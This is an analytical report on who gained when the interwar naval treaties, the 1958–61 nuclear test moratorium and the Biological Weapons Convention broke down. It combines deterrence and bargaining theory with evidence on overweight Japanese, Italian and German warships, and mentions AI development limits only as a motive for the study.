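# Who gained when past arms limitation agreements broke down

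## The three agreements, how each ended, and what counts as a gain

In an arms limitation agreement, states cap, suspend or give up a type of weapon, or an activity the weapon depends on, such as testing. Most of these agreements leave each party able to resume what it gave up, which raises the worry that a party that leaves or cheats will gain an advantage over those that comply. Three twentieth-century cases can be used to test that worry. Japan left the naval treaties of Washington (1922) and London (1930), which lapsed at the end of 1936. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in September 1961, after a halt of almost three years. It also ran a large secret biological weapons programme in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Proposals for an international limit on AI development now raise the same worry, which is one reason to study these cases.

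### The naval treaties

After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept building capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were the main warships of the day, which worried Britain. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, trace the conference that followed to voters who feared new arms races and governments short of money. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the resulting treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped total capital ship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922, in Foreign Relations of the United States). The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3. Tonnage was measured in standard displacement, the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped for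 sea but without fuel or reserve feed water. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no party could lay down a new one for ten years. Aircraft carriers had separate tonnage totals in the same ratio.

The totals were ceilings for replacement ships, and the fleets of 1922 matched them only roughly. The ships that each navy could keep or finish came to 525,850 tons for the United States, 558,950 for the British Empire and 301,320 for Japan. Japan's tonnage was therefore 57 per cent of the American figure.

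A separate clause froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. The United States could build no new bases on its Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, except in Hawaii and on islands near the coasts of the mainland, Alaska and the Panama Canal Zone. Britain accepted the same limit for Hong Kong and its island possessions east of 110° east, a line that left Singapore outside the ban. Japan accepted it for Formosa, the Kuriles, the Bonins and several other island groups. The freeze also covered repair facilities and coastal guns. A battle fleet loses much of its value thousands of miles from a dockyard, so Japan's 315,000 tons counted for more in Japanese waters than the ratio suggests.

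The parties promised to tell each other which capital ships and carriers they were replacing, and to report each replacement's keel-laying date, completion date, dimensions and standard displacement. No party had the right to board another's ships to check these figures, so governments could build ships heavier than they declared.

The Washington treaty also limited a cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without limiting how many cruisers a navy could have. In London in 1930 the American, British and Japanese governments closed that gap with totals, in tons, that no navy was to exceed on 31 December 1936:

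| Category | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60% |
| Other cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

Japan got a better ratio here than in battleships, about 70 per cent of the American total across the four categories. The London text, which NavWeaps reproduces as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the pause in capital ship building to the end of 1936, with an exception for France and Italy. A party that felt threatened by an outside power's shipbuilding could raise its own totals after telling the others why, and the others could then raise theirs in proportion.

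Both treaties could end without anyone breaking them. The London limits expired on 31 December 1936 by their own terms. The Washington treaty would continue past that date unless a party gave two years' notice, and notice from one party ended the treaty for all. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. It invoked the treaty's termination article in its formal letter, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935). In an accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to end the ratio system. He said it had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, that they had refused, and that it had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement".

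American officials regretted the decision but did not dispute its legality. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, accepted that any nation may decline to renew a treaty and noted that this one would remain in force for two more years. Davis, in *The Chairman of the American Delegation (Davis) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram sent the day before the notice arrived, had advised against punishing Japan for "doing something she has a legal right to do". He thought Japan's illegal act was its breach of the Nine Power Treaty, a separate 1922 agreement to respect China's independence and territory.

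Talks on a replacement opened in London on 9 December 1935, according to the State Department's *London Naval Conference, 1935*. Japan's delegates asked for a "common upper limit", one ceiling for every navy. According to a 1936 American statement hosted by ibiblio, this meant changing the ratio from 5:5:3 to 5:5:5 or 3:3:3, and equal fleets would have made Japan superior because the countries differed in their needs and vulnerability. The Japanese delegates walked out on 15 January 1936. The Wanganui Chronicle reported in *Japan Withdraws* (1936) that their spokesman denied any wish to build up to the British and American level. The U.S. Naval Institute writes that American and British leaders took the news calmly because they expected to win any race that followed.

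The walkout had no legal effect on the treaties, which still had eleven and a half months to run. The three governments kept using the treaties' procedures, and the correspondence listed in the State Department's *Retention of naval tonnage by the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan* runs to 30 December 1936. The United States, Britain and France had meanwhile signed a successor, which NavWeaps reproduces as *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It limited types of ship but set no national totals. Japan did not join it, and the building race began when the old totals lapsed at the end of the year.

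### The nuclear test moratorium

The moratorium, or temporary halt, on nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 was based on parallel public statements by the Soviet, American and British governments, with no common text and no inspectors.

The Soviet legislature decreed a unilateral halt to nuclear tests on 31 March 1958 but left the government free to resume if other nuclear powers kept testing, which they did. On 22 August, Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. He would extend the halt year by year if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, agreed to talks from 31 October but criticised the offer in press replies, which Arkadev (1958)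 sent to the United Nations with his *Letter dated 6 September 1958 from the Acting Permanent Representative*. Khrushchev objected that a year was exactly what a country needed to prepare its next test series, and claimed that Western tests had already released the Soviet Union from its decree.

All three powers then hurried through last tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union kept testing for some days after the talks opened. On 7 November Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, declared that these later Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation under its offer. He kept the halt anyway, "for the time being", and the Soviet tests stopped. The American government was therefore formally free to test when the moratorium began, and the moratorium continued because nobody chose to test.

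In late August 1959 the Soviet government pledged not to resume nuclear testing unless "the Western Powers" did, as The Press reported in *Atom Tests* (1959). On 29 December Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the American halt would expire two days later. The United States considered itself free to resume testing but would announce any resumption in advance, and it would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments in the meantime. The Soviet pledge therefore still stood in January 1960, when the American government was committed only to giving notice.

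France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first nuclear device in February 1960. The Soviet government could argue that this freed it from its pledge, since France was a Western power and an American ally. But the pledge concerned powers that "resume" tests, and France had none to resume. The same Soviet statement also named only the American and British governments as partners for a permanent ban. It seems more likely that the French test did not free the Soviet government, though the wording is loose enough to leave this arguable.

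The Geneva talks meanwhile made little headway. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, describe a long dispute over inspection. The Americans wanted to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and the Soviets for a time demanded what amounted to a veto over these visits. The two sides' positions drew closer in the spring of 1960, but relations soured after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May.

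The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the Soviet news agency TASS broadcast the decision to resume nuclear testing on the evening of 30 August 1961, Washington time. The first explosion followed less than two days later, on 1 September. The White House (1961) called the decision hypocritical and said the Soviet government's stated reason, the crisis over Berlin, was a pretext it had created itself. The White House did not allege the breach of any treaty. A British statement, in a newspaper report on Papers Past, noted that such tests take a long time to arrange, so the preparations must have gone on during the Geneva talks. That September, the CIA (1961) treated earlier secret explosions as only a possibility.

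### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, along with weapons designed to deliver them. This is an outright ban, unlike the limits the naval treaties set on warships. The convention provides for no inspections. A party that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto.

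The Soviet government was beginning a massive expansion of its offensive programme just as it signed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, dates the programme from the 1920s to some point in or after the 1990s. Much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Other governments had little reliable information about it. Leitenberg and Zilinskas rate American intelligence on the subject in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value.

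The programme continued for a time under Russia after the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. Russian officials briefly admitted to it under President Yeltsin, but Russia's official position since then has been that no offensive programme existed. The convention that the programme violated is still in force.

### Violation, evasion and lawful withdrawal

A violator is a state that does what an agreement forbids while the agreement binds it. The Soviet Union's biological programme made it a violator from March 1975 onward. Before then, it had only the weaker duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty it had signed.

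Japan's departure from the naval treaties was a lawful withdrawal, not a violation. A lawful withdrawal means leaving an agreement by giving the notice its text provides for. Any overweight ship Japan built while a treaty was in force would still be a violation, whatever notice it gave later.

The Soviet resumption of testing in 1961 is harder to classify. The Soviet government went back on a public pledge, at least on the narrower reading of that pledge, and gave almost no warning. But there was no binding text to violate, and the American government had declared itself free to test twenty months earlier. It is fair to say that the Soviet government broke its word, but the documents don't support calling it a violator.

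A state evades a limit when it keeps to the letter of it but still obtains much of what the limit was meant to deny. The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count toward any total. Japan laid down a small carrier, the *Ryūjō*, in 1929, and the London treaty of 1930 redefined carriers to include those of any displacement. Preparing for tests during the moratorium was similar. The statements of 1958 and 1959 covered only explosions, so a government could design bombs and ready a test site without breaking its promise.

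These distinctions affect who gains because they determine what the other side knows and is free to do. Japan's notice gave its rivals two years to plan and released every party from the limits on the same day. The Soviet announcement of August 1961 removed any reason for the American government to hold back but gave it no time to prepare. Because the Soviet biological programme was secret, the compliant states, those that stay within a limit until it ends, went on observing the ban while another party broke it. Arms control writers use "breakout" for a rapid move past a limit, open or secret, meant to gain a lead before others respond. The term describes 1961 well, but it fits a biological programme that ran for decades only loosely, and it hardly fits a withdrawal with two years' notice.

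### Three measures of gain

Whether a state gained depends on what one measures, and three quantities are worth keeping apart: the lead, its duration and its use.

The lead is the difference in the limited weapon between the state that left or broke the limit and the states that complied, measured when the limit failed. For the naval treaties, that means ships afloat and under construction on 31 December 1936. For the moratorium, it means what each side's weapons and designers could do on 1 September 1961. For the Biological Weapons Convention, which never failed as a treaty, the nearest equivalent date is the end of the Soviet Union in December 1991, and the comparison covers agents, production plants and means of delivery. A state can gain while still behind: Japan started from three-fifths of the American battleship ceiling, and a rise to four-fifths would have been a real gain even though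 its navy would still have been smaller.

Duration is the time until the compliant states drew level. It depends heavily on the head start, which is the time between one side's first move past a limit and the other side's effective response, but what counts as effective is debatable. Kennedy ordered underground tests to resume on 5 September 1961, four days after the first Soviet explosion (Kennedy, 1961, *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*), and they began in the middle of the month. The United States did not test in the atmosphere until the spring of 1962. The Soviet head start was therefore about two weeks if the first American explosion counts as the response, or more than half a year if only atmospheric tests count.

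Use concerns whether a state could achieve a military or political goal with its lead, such as winning a battle, deterring an attack or extracting a concession. A state may hold a large lead for years and get nothing from it. For instance, it cannot openly threaten anyone with a secret weapon without admitting that it has one, which exposes the violation.

Judgements about use should also compare what happened with what would have happened had the limit held. For Japan, that includes the chance of no war at all. Japan lost the Pacific War and the Soviet Union ceased to exist, but neither outcome shows by itself that the state would have done better by staying within the limit. Fatton (2017), in *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, argues that leaving was rational for the Japanese navy as an institution and was also a decisive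 step towards war with the United States. If he is right, an assessment of what Japan gained by leaving should count its losses in that war as well as the ships.

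## What theory predicts about the side that moves first

A state that breaks or leaves an arms limit gains only as much as the other parties let it keep. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued this in "After Detection—What?", an article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Most of the disarmament debate at the time was about how to catch violators. Iklé thought that catching them achieved little unless the injured state then acted, because whether a violator gains depends on the political and military consequences. A government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it believes it can discourage, avoid or withstand the response.

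### Detection without a response

*The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a RAND research memorandum, lists four consequences a violator might fear: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and military measures that go further. Iklé expected world opinion to have little effect because people forget quickly. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) reports that he also thought political and economic sanctions would affect cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and would probably need military measures behind them.

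Restoring the old balance is a weak deterrent, since the violator ends up no worse off than if it had never cheated. Suppose it has a one-in-four chance of escaping any response and gaining an advantage worth 100 units. If failure only restores the old balance, its expected gain is 25 units, so cheating looks worthwhile. Cheating stops being worthwhile only if failure leaves the violator worse off by more than about 33 units. Iklé therefore wanted the injured state to rearm until the violator was worse off than before it cheated.

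He doubted that democracies would do this. It requires what he called a "double sacrifice" of a heavier defence burden and the risk of a fiercer arms race, which the public will accept only if it finds the evidence authoritative and impartial. A government may also value its long-term policies more than punishing a violation that has already happened. And the violator can exploit the weaknesses of whatever international body judges the case. Only the point about public opinion applies especially to democracies, but it may be the most important, since a secret violator can usually keep the evidence ambiguous.

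Later cases mostly support Iklé. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied German violations of the Versailles treaty, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, and violations by Iraq and North Korea. In every case but the radar, the violator generally cared more about violating than other governments cared about stopping it. Britain and France, for instance, had tired of enforcing Versailles by 1927. The Soviet government expected the United States to find the radar but built it anyway because it thought it could tolerate the response. American governments demanded the radar's removal for more than six years and succeeded, though Koch and colleagues think the Soviet Union might have held out longer if Gorbachev had not come to power. Their sample contains only violations, so it cannot show how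 often fear of a response stops states from violating agreements.

The economist Thomas Schelling described a sanction that requires much less resolve. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960 during the test moratorium, Schelling (2005) wrote that the main sanction behind any arms agreement is the expectation that each side will abstain only if the other does. He thought this probably helped to explain why the moratorium had lasted. A government that wants to test, and holds back only because its rival does, needs no courage to start again. But resuming tests is a restorative measure in Iklé's sense, so the violator risks losing only what it gained. The sanction also works less well when the injured state does not want to build the weapon in question.

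### When cheating pays

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin started from the premise that potential enemies share an interest in military cooperation. The temptation to cheat remains, and its strength depends on the size of existing forces, how long it takes to build a useful lead, and the other side's ability to respond.

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the problem into a bargaining model. One state may secretly arm. The other watches for this and can respond with sanctions, a build-up of its own or war. In each period an attempt to arm costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes visible at once. If the attempt fails, the other state detects it with probability τ. Let G be what the arming state gains from success, compared with its position after punishment, and let S be the total that a deal saves the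 two sides, which is also the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. The factor δ, slightly below 1, discounts the next period. When the watching state relies on its own intelligence, a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain minus the cost of trying. With invented values of k = 1, G = 50, S = 10 and δ close to 1, the deal needs a detection rate of about one in three if an attempt succeeds one time in ten, and about seven in eight if it succeeds one time in five. A modest increase in the speed of arming can therefore make an agreement unworkable.

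Existing forces matter because they affect G. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance less. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* gives a similar rule for nuclear forces, which is to set the permitted total so high that only a violation too big to hide could overwhelm it. By this reasoning, a total ban such as the Biological Weapons Convention gives a state more reason to cheat than a ceiling on fleets that are already large.

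Capital ships were also easy to limit because they took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty advised in 1932 that nobody needed inspections to establish the number of ships or the size of their guns. Small excesses in tonnage could go unnoticed, but the Admiralty thought them marginal and expected a large excess to be discovered.

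In the model, a state that responds slowly to a rival's build-up can still benefit from signing an agreement. If monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing else, the state sees the build-up at once and responds as quickly as it would have without an agreement. It loses nothing by signing, and both sides save money until the build-up begins. This assumes that the agreement does not itself slow the response. If designers leave, shipyards close or test sites decay while a limit is in force, the compliant state is worse placed than if it had never signed.

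### Why states refuse inspection

Coe and Vaynman explain why states often do not welcome better monitoring, even if it makes cheating less rewarding. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see other things, some of which would help an attacker. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to expose cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

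Britain resisted arms inspections between the wars partly because it feared they would expose its military weakness. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty to defend France against German attack, and ministers feared that French inspectors would see how little the promise was worth. American officials worried about what the Japanese would learn from inspections about the Philippines' defences.

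Iraq after 1991 was a more extreme case. The security office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons.

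British cabinet papers and recordings of Saddam's meetings are good evidence that these fears were real, because neither government was addressing the public. They do not prove that Britain would have accepted inspectors if its stores had been full. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles suggests careful design can ease the problem. American negotiators proposed a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

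The Biological Weapons Convention fits the theory less well. Germ weapons are easy to hide among civilian work, so Coe and Vaynman would expect states either to accept intrusive inspections or to sign nothing. Instead, states signed a ban with no inspections. Perhaps the governments that meant to comply saw little military value in the weapons and so did not much fear that others would cheat. Koch and colleagues, using this convention as their example, argue that some such agreements will inevitably be violated but may still be worth having for the norms they set.

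### A simple catch-up model

How much a successful cheat gains, and for how long, depends on how fast each side builds. Suppose two states start level, and a violator builds v units a month for h months before the compliant state responds. The violator's lead is then v × h units. The compliant state now builds c units a month while the violator continues at v. If c is larger than v, the lead shrinks by c − v units a month and closes after v × h / (c − v) months. Otherwise it never closes.

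With v = 3, c = 5 and h = 24, the lead peaks at 72 units and disappears 36 months later, so the violator is ahead for 60 months. The table keeps v at 3 and varies c and h.

| Head start (months) | Compliant state's rate (units a month) | Peak lead (units) | Months from response to parity | Total months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 5 | 72 | 36 | 60 |
| 12 | 5 | 36 | 18 | 30 |
| 48 | 5 | 144 | 72 | 120 |
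| 24 | 4 | 72 | 72 | 96 |
| 24 | 7 | 72 | 18 | 42 |
| 24 | 10 | 72 | about 10 | about 34 |
| 24 | 3 | 72 | never | no end |

Either halving the head start or raising the compliant state's rate from 5 units a month to 7 cuts the catch-up period from 36 months to 18. But the shorter head start also halves the peak lead of 72 units, while faster building leaves it unchanged. Multiplying the average lead by the months it lasts gives one measure of both size and duration, which is 2,160 unit-months in the original example, 1,512 with the faster rate and 540 with the shorter head start. Faster building also has diminishing returns. Going from 4 units a month to 5 shortens the catch-up period by 36 months, while going from 7 to 10 shortens it by fewer than 8, and no rate can make the lead last less time than the head start.

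The head start mainly affects the size of the violator's advantage, while the compliant state's building rate determines whether that advantage ends. That rate depends on latent capacity, meaning the industry, staff and knowledge that the limit doesn't cover and that the state can later use to build the weapon. The head start is the time the compliant state takes to notice the violation, decide on a response (Iklé's main worry) and begin it. How long it takes to begin depends on readiness, meaning how soon the state could resume what it had suspended.

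A state that starts from behind needs a longer head start to get in front. If the violator in the example begins 100 units behind, 24 months of unanswered building gain it 72 units but still leave it 28 behind. Japan also started from behind, and because its withdrawal freed its rivals from the limits too, it could get a head start only if they were slow to build.

### Where the model fails

In the model, a lead matters until the other side closes it, but a state may use its lead before then. A violator that attacks in month 24 fights with 72 extra units, and the units its victim could have built by month 60 may come too late to help. A government that expects its lead to shrink also has a reason to act early. Schelling thought any advantage in striking first was dangerous, even if both sides had it, because it made war more likely. Where war is a real possibility, the response window (the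 time a compliant state has to act before it loses its position) may be much shorter than the time it needs to catch up.

In other cases the model exaggerates the gain, because more of the weapon adds nothing. Many people in the 1950s believed that once two countries could each deliver nuclear weapons, all-out war was nearly obsolete. If so, a lead of 72 bombs is worth very little. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that deterrence had stringent requirements and that having the weapons did not guarantee it. Extra bombs matter if they let one side destroy the other's weapons before they can be used. The gain then depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, which a simple comparison of stockpiles does not show.

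A lead in knowledge works differently from a lead in ships or bombs. Schelling noted that nuclear tests show both whether a new design works and how weapons affect targets they have not been tried on before. These results bear on missile defence and on whether missiles, radars and command systems can survive. A state that has not run the test cannot get the answer just by building more bombs, and when each experiment depends on the result of the last, extra money only partly shortens the time needed. But knowledge can also leak or spread to those behind, which some models of AI pauses include as diffusion.

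### Predictions for the historical cases

The theory and the model together give predictions that the record can support or refute.

| Case | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Warship designs under the naval treaties | Hidden excess weight was small, because rivals would have noticed a large excess | Concealed tonnage or guns that changed the likely result of a battle |
| Fleets after 1936 | Japan gained ground while American building lagged, and lost it once American yards built faster | A Japanese share that kept rising after American building had overtaken Japan's |
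| Soviet tests of 1961–62 | The lead in knowledge of weapon effects outlasted the lead in number of tests | American scientists closing both gaps at about the same time |
| American laboratories during the moratorium | The halt did not slow the eventual response, as Coe and Vaynman's argument about slow responders assumes | Losses of staff or test-site readiness that delayed it |
| Soviet biological weapons | Secrecy gave a head start of many years and a large lead, but one that was hard to use | A small lead despite the long head start, or a concession or military success that came from it |
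| Responses in all three cases | Governments delayed costly responses even when the evidence was clear, as Iklé feared | Prompt and expensive responses |

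## What ship designs show about cheating under the naval treaties

While the naval treaties were in force, Japan and Italy built cruisers heavier than the rules allowed, and Germany did the same with battleships. Germany had signed neither the Washington nor the London treaty, but in June 1935 it agreed with Britain to keep its fleet to 35 per cent of the British one, and a second agreement in July 1937 limited its battleships to 35,000 tons. Most of these ships exceeded their declared standard displacement by 12 to 22 per cent, and Japan's Mogami class exceeded it by more. The British Admiralty had expected small excesses to pass unnoticed and large ones to be discovered, and these ships give some idea of how large an excess could escape notice.

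### Declared and actual weights

The German figures are the most reliable because they come from the navy's own files. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) reports that on 13 November 1935 the German naval attaché in London told the Admiralty the two ships would each displace 26,000 tons. An internal memorandum of February 1938, in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships*, gives the actual figure as 31,300 tons. It also lists *Bismarck* at 41,700 tons, though Germany had declared 35,000. NavWeaps puts the excess for *Bismarck* at 7,600 tons rather than 6,700. The ship was still under construction when the navy wrote its memorandum, which may explain the difference.

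Figures for the cruisers come from secondary works and are less exact. An unsigned history of Japan's Myōkō class on Weapons and Warfare reports that the first ship completed, *Nachi*, displaced 13,338 metric tons on trial, with part of her fuel and stores aboard. She was designed to displace 11,850 in that condition. The history gives her standard displacement as about 11,250 tons, which seems to come from applying the same percentage excess to the treaty limit of 10,000. If the extra weight was all structure and equipment, her standard displacement was nearer 11,460 tons. Military Wiki's *Myōkō class cruiser* gives 11,633.

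Navypedia's *Mogami light / heavy cruisers* gives the class's standard displacement as 8,500 tons declared, 9,500 tons in the 1931 design and 11,200 tons in the last two ships completed. It lists no true figure for *Mogami* as first completed in 1935. The ship's standard displacement was probably already around 11,000 tons, because it displaced 13,758 tons fully loaded, only 123 tons less than the last two ships.

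Italy's *Gorizia*, a Zara-class cruiser, came to 11,683 tons, according to Military Wiki. The naval historian H. Trevor Lenton, quoted by a contributor to Model Shipwrights, estimated that Britain's cruiser *Kent* also exceeded the treaty limit, at about 10,600 tons, and that none of its sister ships stayed within it. He seems to mean the late 1930s, since he mentions approaching war. He doubted that the Admiralty ever told the government about this.

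| Ship or class | Declared figure or limit (tons) | Actual standard displacement (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myōkō class (Japan) | 10,000 | 11,250 to 11,633 | 12 to 16% |
| Mogami class (Japan), 1931 design | 8,500 | 9,500 | 12% |
| Mogami class (Japan), last two ships | 8,500 | 11,200 | 32% |
| *Gorizia*, Zara class (Italy) | 10,000 | 11,683 | 17% |
| *Scharnhorst* (Germany) | 26,000 | 31,300 | 20% |
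| *Bismarck* (Germany) | 35,000 | 41,700 to 42,600 | 19 to 22% |
| *Kent* (Britain) | 10,000 | about 10,600 | 6% |

Differences of a few hundred tons between sources should not carry much weight. The notes to the British official history of the war at sea, hosted by ibiblio, mention some confusion over how navies computed displacement.

Germany violated the naval treaties with its battleships. The 1938 memorandum is explicit about this, and Erich Raeder, who had commanded the German navy, did not dispute the violation when his own lawyer asked him about it at Nuremberg (*Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, Battleship Bismarck Website). The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) was therefore wrong to conclude that the evidence did not support the charge against Germany over these ships. It also concluded that the signatories in general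 appeared to have honoured the treaties.

### Design error and intent

A ship can end up overweight without anyone having meant to cheat, because designers have to estimate the weight of thousands of parts before the ship is built, and they can get it wrong.

About one-third of *Nachi*'s excess weight seems to have been intentional and two-thirds accidental. The original Myōkō design was right at the treaty limit. The Japanese naval staff then added torpedo tubes, anti-aircraft guns and living quarters, which it calculated would add 500 metric tons, so it knew the ships would break the limit. But *Nachi* came out 1,488 metric tons over the original design, almost 1,000 tons more than the staff had calculated.

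The cheating on the Mogami class was more deliberate from the start. The naval staff wanted fifteen guns, twelve torpedo tubes, a speed of 37 knots and magazines that could withstand 8-inch shells, all on 8,500 tons. Navypedia describes this as hopeless, and the design had reached 9,500 tons by 1931, when the first two ships were laid down. The further growth to about 11,000 tons looks more like error, though the Japanese navy does not seem to have corrected the declared figure.

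Raeder claimed the German excess tonnage had also built up gradually. He said Germany expected to have very few battleships and wanted them to be hard to sink, so the navy kept adding internal bulkheads during construction. Designers and shipyards also lacked experience because they had not built a heavy warship for many years. He said Germany had reported the original design figures but not the later growth.

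This may be true of *Scharnhorst*, but it cannot explain everything in the 1938 memorandum, which also covers a planned class of 56,200 tons and lists three possible figures to give the British: 46,850, 45,000 and 43,000. Each figure has its own false draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline), which gets shallower as the tonnage falls. Somebody had worked out consistent false dimensions for ships that the yards had not begun. The reason, also given in the memorandum, was that one naval department advised against notifying a higher tonnage than Britain, Russia or Japan would probably publish, so that nobody could blame Germany for an arms race.

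The British prosecutor asked Raeder why he hadn't told Britain that the ships had turned out 20 per cent heavier for defensive reasons. Raeder first replied that he could not say. When shown the memorandum's explanation, he said it concerned future ships and added that Germany had not wanted to seem to be increasing its ships' offensive power. The tribunal's record, on the website PHDN, describes the displacement details as "falsified by 20 percent". The sources used for this report include no comparable papers for Italy, so Italian intent has to be inferred from the ships.

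### What the weight bought

Each navy used its extra tonnage differently. In the Myōkō class, the deliberate excess went mainly to torpedoes and anti-aircraft guns. The designer, Hiraga Yuzuru, had persuaded the naval staff to accept ten 8-inch guns and no torpedoes, because he thought torpedoes stored above the engine rooms would endanger the ship. The staff's torpedo specialists had them restored. The ten guns, which Military Wiki calls the heaviest armament of any cruiser class of the time, were therefore already part of the design that met the limit.

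Italy favoured armour over guns and speed in its Zara class cruisers. They carried eight 8-inch guns, two fewer than the Myōkō class, and reached 32 knots, against a designed 35.5 for the Myōkō. But their armour was up to 150 millimetres thick, compared with 102 on the side of a Myōkō. Trovestar ranks the Zara class among the best protected heavy cruisers of the 1930s, and judges that Italy could get that protection only by breaking the treaty limit.

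In *Bismarck* the weight also went mostly into protection. NavWeaps describes a German preference for armour over guns and speed. One of the designers, Heinrich Schlüter, still thought the side armour should reach further below the waterline, but the navy could not make the change because the ship was already 7,600 tons over the agreed limit and others were proposing to cut its weight. So weight still constrained the German designers, though at a higher limit than the agreed one.

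### What it cost

Extra weight makes a ship float lower and move more slowly. Only about 6 feet of *Nachi*'s side armour showed above the water amidships, and a foot at the bow and stern, according to Weapons and Warfare. In any sort of sea, damage to the hull could let in a lot of water. The Japanese navy ran speed trials with the four ships unrealistically light, and even then only two exceeded their designed speed.

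The worst damage came from loading ships with weapons while trying to keep their weight down. The London treaty set no limit on warships of 600 tons or less, and Japan used the gap to build small, heavily armed torpedo boats. One of them, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in March 1934 because it was top-heavy. In response, the navy revised the Mogami class during construction, lowering the superstructure of all four ships, removing the aircraft hangar, and cutting the boilers in the last two from ten to eight.

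These changes did not cure the weakness of the hulls, which the builders had welded to save weight. *Mogami*'s hull bent in even slight seas during her trials. In September 1935 a typhoon struck Japan's Fourth Fleet during manoeuvres and tore the bows off two destroyers. *Mogami* and *Mikuma*, both only weeks in service, suffered serious hull damage in a typhoon, and the navy suspended work on their sisters *Suzuya* and *Kumano*.

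In the summer of 1936 Japanese designers produced a stronger version. They replaced most of the heavily loaded welds with rivets, reinforced the hull lengthwise and added large bulges along the sides for stability. Top speed fell from 37 knots to 35. Navypedia dates the completion of *Suzuya*, *Kumano* and the rebuilt *Mikuma* to October 1937, and of the rebuilt *Mogami* to February 1938. Japan therefore seems to have had none of its four most overweight cruisers ready for service when the treaties lapsed on 31 December 1936.

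The accidents happened because Japan wanted more weapons than ships of the treaty tonnage could carry, but still tried to stay close to that limit. Cheating alone does not explain them, since a navy that ignored the limits altogether could have built stronger hulls from the beginning.

### Ships built for conversion

Some Japanese preparations broke no rule. By 1931 Japan had used up its London allowance of cruisers with 8-inch guns, so it gave the Mogami class fifteen 6.1-inch guns, the largest allowed in the other cruiser category. The naval staff also required that the yards be able to swap the turrets quickly for 8-inch ones. Each of the four ships received ten 8-inch guns between January 1939 and April 1940. The ships were illegally heavy, but changing their guns was lawful because the limits had ended two years before the work began.

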